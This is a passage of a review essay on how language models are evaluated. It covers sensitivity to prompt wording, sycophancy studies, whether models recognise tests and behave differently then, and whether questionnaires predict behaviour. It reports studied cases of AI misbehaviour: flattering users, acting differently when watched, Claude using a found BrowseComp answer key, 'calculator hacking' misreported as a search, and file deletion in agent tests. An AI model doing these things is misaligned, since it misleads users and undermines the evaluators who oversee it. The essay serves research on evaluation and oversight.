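The judge removed most of the instability on ARC-Challenge but much less on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the rank correlation to 0.80, so the GPQA average of 0.50 means the order often changed considerably. Adding three commercial models raised that average to 0.90, probably because they were much stronger and ranked above the others under every template.

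Human annotators also graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Wording therefore changed the answers even where it hardly changed average scores.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They altered the questions of existing benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the right answer, and tested six open models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They made four kinds of change:

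- damage to words, such as typos, missing small words and stray spaces
- padding, meaning quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases by GPT-4o

A judge compared 2,400 original questions with versions whose words had been damaged, to check that the questions were still answerable. It found that five of the damaged versions had lost essential information, and human experts largely agreed with its verdicts on a smaller sample.

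The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Unaltered score | Damaged words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

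Each figure is the worst of several, so a typical change did less harm. Claude lost 6.5 points when stray spaces appeared inside the text, but an average of 3.2 across all six ways of damaging words. Padding with spaces raised Claude's score by 1.5 points. Extra spaces around punctuation alone lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and Claude's by 0.2. The effects also differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from damaged words runs from 4 to 17 points.

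Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure does not cover GPT-5 or Claude.

Damaged words had their largest effect on programming tasks, where Qwen3-32B fell from 37% to 1%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs didn't run. Such a change probably doesn't preserve the meaning, since a space inside a name changes the code.

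### Changed answers and changed scores

Brittlebench also divides up the variance in a model's results. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given wording and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variance of the questions' average scores, and is large if the model gets some questions right under every wording and others wrong under every wording. V(prompt) is the variance in scores across different wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions. Romanou and colleagues call V(prompt)'s share of the total variance the brittleness score. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

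The share can be large even when wording has little effect on the model's average score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each asked in many wordings. It always gets 350 right and always gets 150 wrong. It gets each of the other 500 right under a random half of the wordings, chosen separately for each question. Its accuracy is then close to 60% under every wording, and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each of the 500 changeable questions has a variance of 0.25 across wordings and the rest have none, so V(prompt) is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125 / 0.24, or about 52%.

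This is because V(prompt) includes the interaction between question and wording, which mostly averages out over a long test. With *N* questions, the model's accuracy would vary between wordings with a standard deviation of √(0.125/*N*), which is 1.1 points for 1,000 questions and 3.5 points for 100. On a 100-question test, the best and worst of 20 wordings would typically differ by about 13 points, even though none has a lasting advantage.

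*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on random subsets of benchmark questions and found this kind of instability. For one small model, each of five 200-question subsets of MMLU had a different best prompt.

Real models fall between this invented case and one where the same wording is always worst. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template on each question, then compared the average of these gaps with the gap between the best and worst overall scores. If the same templates were best and worst on every question, the two numbers would be equal. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap in overall scores was 54% smaller on average, so more than half of the sensitivity came from templates that suited some questions and not others. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the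 gap in overall scores was only 15% smaller, because a few templates did badly on nearly all the questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hua and colleagues' templates were fluent paraphrases. The closest match in Brittlebench is its own paraphrases, which lowered the scores of Claude and Qwen3-32B by half a point or less. The two studies nearly agree on the effect of paraphrasing, except for GPT-5. Brittlebench's larger losses come mainly from damaged words and padding, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. The program that added typos selected each word with a probability of one half, a much higher rate than most people's typing would produce.

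The scoring method probably explains some of the other losses. Brittlebench's program reads the answer from a marked place in the model's output, so a right answer elsewhere gets no credit. When Llama 3.1 8B received worked examples and a prompt padded with quotation marks, it scored 10.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read, and a judge might have given credit for some of those answers.

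Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile. They also tested Claude with its reasoning written out, which reduced its loss from damaged words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, so more reasoning wouldn't have helped it much. Both models were about a year old when this version of the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently.

They also ran each combination of question and wording only once, so, as they acknowledge, V(prompt) includes random variation between attempts and the prompt share is an upper bound. This may be one reason they attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to wording, while Messing, who used repeated runs and four prompts that all specified the answer format, attributed 2.7% to prompts.

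The two studies also summarise rankings differently. Brittlebench's 63% figure includes any change in the order of six models, even a swap between two neighbours. One such swap lowers the rank correlation only to 0.94, and Brittlebench's average correlations were 0.82 for typos and 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases. Among Hua's seven models, one swap lowers it to 0.96, and the average with the judge was 0.95 on ARC-Challenge, so Hua's rankings also changed, either often or by several places at a time. Both results matter to an evaluator choosing between two close competitors, but much less to one separating strong models from weak ones.

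### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to test every combination of the factors that differ between the two studies. Each model would answer every question several times under each wording, including fluent templates, padding, light typos, and heavy typos, both with and without extended reasoning. Researchers would then score the same recorded answers with both a rigid program and a judge, and have people check a sample.

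With one wording, *N* questions and *R* runs, the error variance in how a model compares with the others, if the questions stay the same, is

σ²(model × wording) + σ²(model × question × wording)/*N* + σ²(run)/(*NR*)

Only the first term remains when the test is long, so it determines whether wording really changes rankings. If Hua and colleagues are right, this term should be large with the rigid program and close to zero with the judge. If models have trouble with damaged text, the term should stay large for typos with both scoring methods. If limited reasoning is the problem, the term should shrink when models reason for longer. Repeated runs of the unaltered prompts would show how often rankings change by chance alone.

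Testing eight models on 500 questions, with 20 wordings, two levels of reasoning and three runs, would require 480,000 answers. Mizrahi and colleagues' study was more than ten times as large.

### Models that use tools

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, ran part of such an experiment. They gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. They also varied how they read the answers and whether the models could use tools. For each pair of models, they measured the spread in one model's lead over the other across the wordings. In the invented example of A and B, the lead goes from +6 to −6, so the spread is 12 points.

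Their results without tools support Hua and colleagues. On questions about networks of connected points, the median spread was 25 points when they read the answer from the probabilities of the first letter and 5 points when they read it from a marked answer line. The method made almost no difference on questions about molecules and music. When they used the answer line, no model led another by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed it by more than 5 under another.

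Tools made many comparisons less stable. On the molecule questions, a program could calculate the answer exactly, and access to it raised every model's accuracy by at least 23 points. But the models had to decide whether to call the program, and for some of them the decision depended on the wording. A model's accuracy under wording *w* is

accuracy = *a*₀ + *c* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

where *c* is the share of questions on which it calls a tool under that wording, *a*₁ is its accuracy when it does and *a*₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model gets 98% right with the tool and 50% without it. If it always calls the tool under one wording but calls it only 60% of the time under another, its accuracy falls from 98% to 79%. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order in this way on the molecule questions, each leading by more than 5 points under one wording and trailing by more than 5 under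 another.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this explanation in several ways. When they put the program's result into the prompt, so that no call was necessary, the median spread on molecule questions fell from 17 points to 2. When three of the models could use their built-in tool-calling format, they called the tool equally often under every wording, and the extra instability disappeared. We would expect both results if the decision to call the tool causes the variation, so this is a good example of a stable process that explains an interaction. But on mathematics problems and questions about financial tables, where the tools supplied only intermediate results, the frequency of calls accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the models' relative scores.

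### Training models to ignore wording

If sensitivity to wording is a property of the model, training might reduce it. Sadrieh found that the obvious method, training on several phrasings of each example, raised average accuracy but did not reliably make answers more consistent. Each phrasing implies a small adjustment to every weight, and for 57% of the weights in one model, at least two phrasings implied adjustments in opposite directions. Sadrieh therefore tried keeping only the adjustments that agreed with the majority direction for each weight.

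In two small models, this nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual questions. It gave no such advantage in two models with 8 billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. The gap between the best and worst templates' average scores also changed little. A model can become consistent by giving a wrong answer every time, as happened on one of six difficult examples Sadrieh inspected.

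### Wording and agreement with the user

Wording can also change how a model treats the user. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether firm pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements, beliefs and convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, and two judges rated the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

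Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher when the input was not a question, which would be about 3.6 points on that scale. It also rose as users expressed more certainty. Telling a model to turn the user's claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The judges differed in strictness, but this did not change the direction of the results. Part of the 24-point difference may come from the rating scale, which counts excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with.

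Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models had to answer only yes or no, so the study didn't need judges to score the answers. However, few real users request this format, and it may itself make the prompt look like a test. Parikh compared a neutral question with a confident version ending in "right?" and a tentative one ending in "maybe?", and repeated the comparison with three basic wordings. The table gives the average percentage of yes answers.

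| Basic wording | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (one option named) | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Is Luna the better choice? (both options named) | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Whether adding "right?" makes models less agreeable depends on the neutral question used for comparison. With the last wording, 81 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and none agreed significantly more. When the prompt named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. A claim that models resist leading questions could therefore depend on which neutral question the evaluator chose. The comparison between "maybe?" and "right?" was much more stable, with at least 102 models agreeing more with "maybe?" in each wording.

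That result seems to conflict with the Institute's finding that models are more sycophantic towards users who sound certain. But Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which expresses certainty without a tag such as "right?". This raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. (The average increase was also 24 points, but on a different measure.) The user's apparent confidence therefore isn't enough to predict agreement, because its effect depends on the grammar of the request. "Correct?" had much the same effect as "right?", so the pattern extends beyond a single word.

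## Whether models behave differently in tests and in use

A model can recognize a test from cues as simple as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". If it behaves better when it detects such cues, safety tests will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may act recklessly if it treats a scenario as a simulation in which its actions have no real consequences.

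### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this gap. An evaluator chooses a behaviour to score, a set of tasks, and two collections of contexts, one resembling tests and the other resembling ordinary use. P_T is the model's average score on the tasks in the test-like contexts, and P_D is its average score on them in the deployment-like contexts. The Evaluation Differential (ED) is

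ED = P_T − P_D

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 2% of test runs and 7% of runs on the same tasks in ordinary use. Its ED for this behaviour is 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05. To compare behaviours with different scales, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, much as in Cohen's *d*. They also add a small constant to the divisor in case the scores hardly vary. In this example, the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the normalised ED is about −0.24.

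The definition of ED does not require the model to recognise a test. ED could differ from zero because the tools work better in the test, or because users phrase their requests differently from the test prompts. ED is also defined for one behaviour at a time, so a model could have an ED of zero for arithmetic and a large one for deception.

To measure ED, the evaluator must give identical responses identical scores in both contexts. Otherwise, a judge that grades test transcripts more strictly would make the model seem to behave differently even if it didn't. The result also depends on which deployment the evaluator considers, since a hospital and a software company use the same model differently. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no P_D to measure.

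Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal ED. Imagine an evaluation that draws half its contexts from each collection and reports only the overall average for two models:

| | Test-like contexts | Deployment-like contexts | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both models average 0.5, so it is impossible to tell from the average which of them has an ED of 1. More runs would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The averages of models A and B hid an interaction with option format in the same way. In both cases, the remedy is to report each context separately.

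Most evaluations include no contexts that resemble deployment. These evaluations would distinguish model 1 from model 2, but they would not distinguish model 1 from a third model that scores 1 in every context. The proof therefore gives evaluators a reason to collect data from ordinary use, though it can't show whether real models have a large ED.

Recognising tests can cause a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use only if the model can tell the two apart, does so without being asked, and then acts differently. Researchers have far more evidence about whether models can tell tests from use than about how this affects their behaviour.

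### Telling tests from use when asked

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave nine leading models a set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which ones came from tests. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

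Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated this experiment in *EvalDetectBench*, using newer tests, more varied real conversations and 12 models. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. They also found two sources of measurement error.

Models' measured ability to recognise tests depended partly on the wording of the question. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that the fixed set had understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. Different questions could also give contradictory results. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts from a software benchmark as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where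 they came from. Both answers are defensible if the benchmark consists of realistic programming problems.

The other source of error was which model had written the real transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six. The model in the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judgments, and every judge found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another may therefore partly measure how well judges distinguish the two models' styles.

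Smaller open models are worse at the task. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on 500 of Needham's chat transcripts. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

Nayan and colleagues argue from a wider set of experiments that evaluation awareness is several abilities. Of the 15 correlations they calculated between different measures of it, only one was significant: models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed (−0.79). That correlation is too strong to be a fluke of running 15 tests. The other 14 results are weaker evidence that the abilities are separate, because even with all 37 models a correlation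 below about 0.32 would not have been significant. Even so, those results make it unwise to rely on a single awareness score.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages and treated their success as evidence of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions are also laid out differently from chat messages, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

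Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately, which gives a 2×2 design:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Real users' prompts, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | Real users' prompts to ChatGPT |

Devbunova instructed a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite the users' prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems without mentioning a test. Devbunova left out prompts that didn't suit these formats. The original benchmark questions were longer than most users' prompts, so Devbunova selected users' prompts that matched the benchmark questions in length, leaving 1,076 of each.

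The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user prompts, as in earlier studies. A paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probes labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
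|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue test | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' prompts | Use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' prompts in benchmark format | Use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to detect benchmark format. It labelled nearly all the reformatted user prompts as tests, but none of the lines from the dialogue test. When users' prompts were rewritten in formal academic language without a benchmark layout, the probe still labelled almost all of them as use, so tone wasn't responsible. Some of the reformatted prompts had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the standard probe's error from 55–70% to about 94%, so the mistake had hidden part of the effect.

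The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer predicts it. However, the paired probe's training and test prompts came from the same four groups, so it might have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's rewriting instead of anything general about tests. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither labelled any of them as tests. A probe that could recognise tests in general should have labelled some of them correctly, unless the model doesn't represent them as tests. The study covers one small model and one simple kind of probe, so larger models may differ.

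Nayan and colleagues gave their open models Devbunova's prompts directly. The best AUROC was only 0.622, and several models that had done well on Needham's transcripts fell to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. Much of these models' apparent ability to recognize tests came from recognizing their format.

If a model behaves differently whenever it sees lettered options, its test scores will be a misleading guide to its behavior in use, whether or not it has any concept of a test. But the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the questions as ordinary requests removes a format effect, but it may not stop a model from recognizing that the questions are a test.

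### Comparing tests with real use

Public collections of conversations are only a rough substitute for the traffic a particular system receives. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) instead used logs from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in their own work. The researchers had a language model summarise the task in each log. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation, with another model playing the user and supplying the tools' responses, so the tasks stayed constant while the surroundings changed.

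Each model then read one real and one simulated transcript and had to pick the one from a test. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. The models noticed a difference when the simulated tasks were safety tests, in which an AI research assistant has a chance to sabotage safety research. They apparently recognized those tests by the unusual tasks rather than the simulated surroundings.

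Souly and colleagues argue that such high-stakes tasks would arouse the same suspicion if they came up in real work, so the tests would still be representative. That is reasonable, but they had no real examples to check it against. Their real transcripts also all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated transcripts each model judged were its own. Given how much the source of a transcript affected judgments in EvalDetectBench, this mismatch may have raised or lowered the 62%.

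Developers can make the comparison on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. The transcripts came from six groups of tests and about 300,000 ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each test group as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning relied mainly on obvious cues in the format. In many of the mislabelled real conversations, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

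Even a classifier this accurate would usually be wrong when it flagged a conversation as a test. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, it would flag that one and about 54 real conversations, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A model that behaved differently whenever a conversation looked like a test would therefore do so in about one real conversation in twenty, often enough for a developer to find the behavior in its traffic.

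### Recognition when nobody asks

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about an interaction afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised a test while responding to the original prompt. The question may have led it to combine clues it had previously ignored.

One alternative is to search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about tests. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, although it was slightly better at identifying these tests when asked. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor guide to how well it can recognise them.

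The rate also depends on what counts as a remark. Williams and colleagues used one monitor to flag explicit reasoning about being in a safety evaluation and another to flag any reasoning about the oversight process. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would cheat on its tasks, the first monitor flagged 1.2% of transcripts and the second flagged 76%. In real conversations, they flagged only 0.018% and 0.12%.

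The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same comparison of stated awareness for another language model, Beam. Beam's output referred to tests about as often in its safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in one test of resistance to misuse.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond what models write by translating their activations into words. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, scoring descriptions by how close the reconstruction was to the original. They applied this method to transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and had a grader look for descriptions that referred to a test.

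Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports how often the descriptions indicated awareness of a test. They did so on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming, though Claude did not mention a test in any of the destructive-action runs. The rate was below 1% in claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to share their data.

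The 26% does not mean that Claude was 26% confident of being in a test, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them referred to a test. If each token had an independent 0.6% chance of producing such a description, the rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

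With ten tokens per transcript, it would be about 6%. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. The method can also miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed. The descriptions can also include invented details.

The comparison between conditions is more persuasive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected awareness to fall when they rewrote test prompts to resemble real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

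Internal and stated awareness don't always occur on the same prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to measure internal awareness in six open models and had a judge rate the models' answers for remarks about tests. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than with a random direction in the activations. The correlations were low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no remarks about tests. Still, an evaluator could not use one measure in place of the other.

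### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of these rates is an Evaluation Differential. Suppose that Claude recognised exactly 26% of the SWE-bench problems and behaved normally on the rest. Recognition could have raised its score by up to 26 percentage points, lowered it, or left it unchanged. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic did not report how Claude performed on matching tasks in ordinary use, which is also needed to calculate the differential.

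Some researchers have studied this question by telling models what kind of situation they are in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and a judge decided whether each model had complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. When told that a grader would assess the response, they complied with 13.2%, as one would expect if models are more careful in tests. But when told that the situation was real, they complied with only 12.2%. If the models were careful because they believed they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should have left compliance unchanged or raised it. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes a model more cautious.

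Nayan and colleagues would have missed most of these effects if they had scored the answers only by searching for keywords. Of their 140 comparisons between a plain request and a labelled one, 21 were significant with the judge but only one with the keyword search.

A model that is told it is in use may also still report a substantial probability that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment put that probability at between 15% and 55%. Telling a model that it is in use therefore does not guarantee that an evaluator measures P_D.

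Heidari and colleagues' review reports mixed results from causal experiments on evaluation awareness. Some found that it makes models appear safer, while others found little effect. Differences between models may partly explain this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between apparently observed and unobserved contexts. Recognizing a test can still affect results in particular cases, as when Claude Opus 4.6 identified the BrowseComp benchmark and used its answer key.

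### Predicting behaviour before release

If evaluation awareness explains why behaviour differs between tests and use, the difference should be large on tests that models easily recognise as tests and small on tests that look like real use.

Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They used the rate of undesirable responses to predict how often the new model would produce them after release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of such simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

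For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across several GPT-5 releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods made a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the existing tests in 7. We would expect this result if evaluation awareness were distorting the existing tests, but OpenAI had also chosen their prompts for difficulty, so they would be unrepresentative even if no model could recognise them.

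The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test, because Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They expected the simulation to predict these rates more accurately than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did so for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and the overall comparison did not support their hypothesis, partly because many rates had hardly changed, which made the simpler assumption hard to improve on.

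The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real system. They estimate that a perfect copy of that system would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. Software differences can therefore cause a large gap between test and use even when the two look equally realistic to the model.

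This case also shows a weakness of ED as a measure of rare behaviour. If the simulation counts as the test, ED is only −0.000335 and normalised ED is about −0.02, which would normally count as negligible. For a behaviour this rare, the ratio of the two rates is more informative than the difference.

So far, evaluation awareness has been more useful for predicting what models can detect than what they do. Researchers could test its effect on behaviour more directly by measuring how readily a model concludes, without prompting, that it is being tested on many kinds of task. Before the model's release, they would then predict the size and direction of the gap between its behaviour in tests and in use for each kind. If recognition causes the gap, the gap should grow with the difference in recognition between test and use. This method would work only for fairly common behaviours. A failure that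 occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

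## Whether stable traits and abilities predict results across tasks

Nobody can test a model in every context, but an evaluator might be able to measure a stable property of the model and use it to predict results in untested contexts. Psychologists do this with people. Personality questionnaires measure traits, which are lasting tendencies such as being careful or talkative, and intelligence tests measure an ability that helps with many kinds of problem. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, with much better results for abilities than for traits.

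### Broad and specific questionnaires

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. The Big Five inventory covers five broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) without mentioning any particular situation, so an item might be about whether the model is cautious. The other questionnaire is based on the theory of planned behaviour, according to which people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, which in turn predict their behaviour. Each of its items concerns one behaviour in one setting, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

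Each model also did four tasks:

- risk-taking: choosing how many cards to turn over when each could bring a reward or a penalty
- sycophancy: answering a moral dilemma, then answering again after reading a conflicting opinion
- honesty: rating its confidence in answers to factual questions, then rating it again on review
- implicit bias: a text version of the implicit association test, which looks for stereotyped associations

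Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. They also wrote two opposing versions of each specific questionnaire. For sycophancy, one version was about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. This gave about 54 observations per model and task, which they used to check whether a model's questionnaire answers correlated with its behaviour across these runs.

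When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.25 on average, or 0.40 excluding the implicit-bias task. On that task the correlation was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. The researchers had expected a negative correlation, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

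The Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, even the best trait's correlation with behaviour averaged only 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, fewer than chance alone would usually produce, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

The specific questions didn't work for every model. The average correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

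### A common cause or priming

A correlation between questionnaire answers and task behaviour within one conversation could arise because training gave the model a tendency that affects both. It could also come from priming, since the questionnaire is still in the model's context when the task begins. A model that has just read several statements about deferring to others may defer more.

Kocielnik and colleagues separated these explanations by moving the questionnaire to a different conversation, where it could no longer prime the behaviour. This test is also more useful to evaluators, since ordinary users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire. The last two columns of the table show how well a model's answers and behaviour in one arrangement correlated with those in the other, under matching settings.

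| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Prediction mostly held for honesty and implicit bias but broke down for sycophancy. The models described their own sycophancy fairly consistently, but whether they gave way to the other opinion depended on whether the questionnaire was in the conversation, which is strong evidence of priming.

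The questionnaire was in the conversation in one arrangement and absent in the other, so the consistency figures don't show whether a model would behave the same way if a researcher repeated a task under the same conditions. Sycophancy might be repeatable when no questionnaire comes first. If so, a better questionnaire could still predict it.

The correlations that survived may come partly from how behaviour was scored. Kocielnik and colleagues reversed the sign of the behaviour score depending on the version of the questionnaire. Suppose a model's bias score is always 0.5, but counts as +0.5 with one version and −0.5 with the other. If the model answers the two versions differently, its answers and behaviour will correlate strongly even though its behaviour never changed. The sign reversal could also explain why behaviour on implicit bias appeared almost perfectly consistent. But both arrangements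 used the same scoring, so the scoring alone can't explain why the questionnaire stopped predicting sycophancy when it was moved. The researchers call their honesty result provisional because they couldn't run one of their checks on it.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Detailed personas made the models' answers more consistent but didn't make any of the other nine models predictable. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious persona may therefore find that it describes itself as cautious but doesn't act that way.

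These correlations all compare runs of the same model. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences in answers between models do correlate with differences in behaviour, so a questionnaire might still help someone choose a model, even if it can't predict how that model will behave from one conversation to the next.

### Traits in different situations

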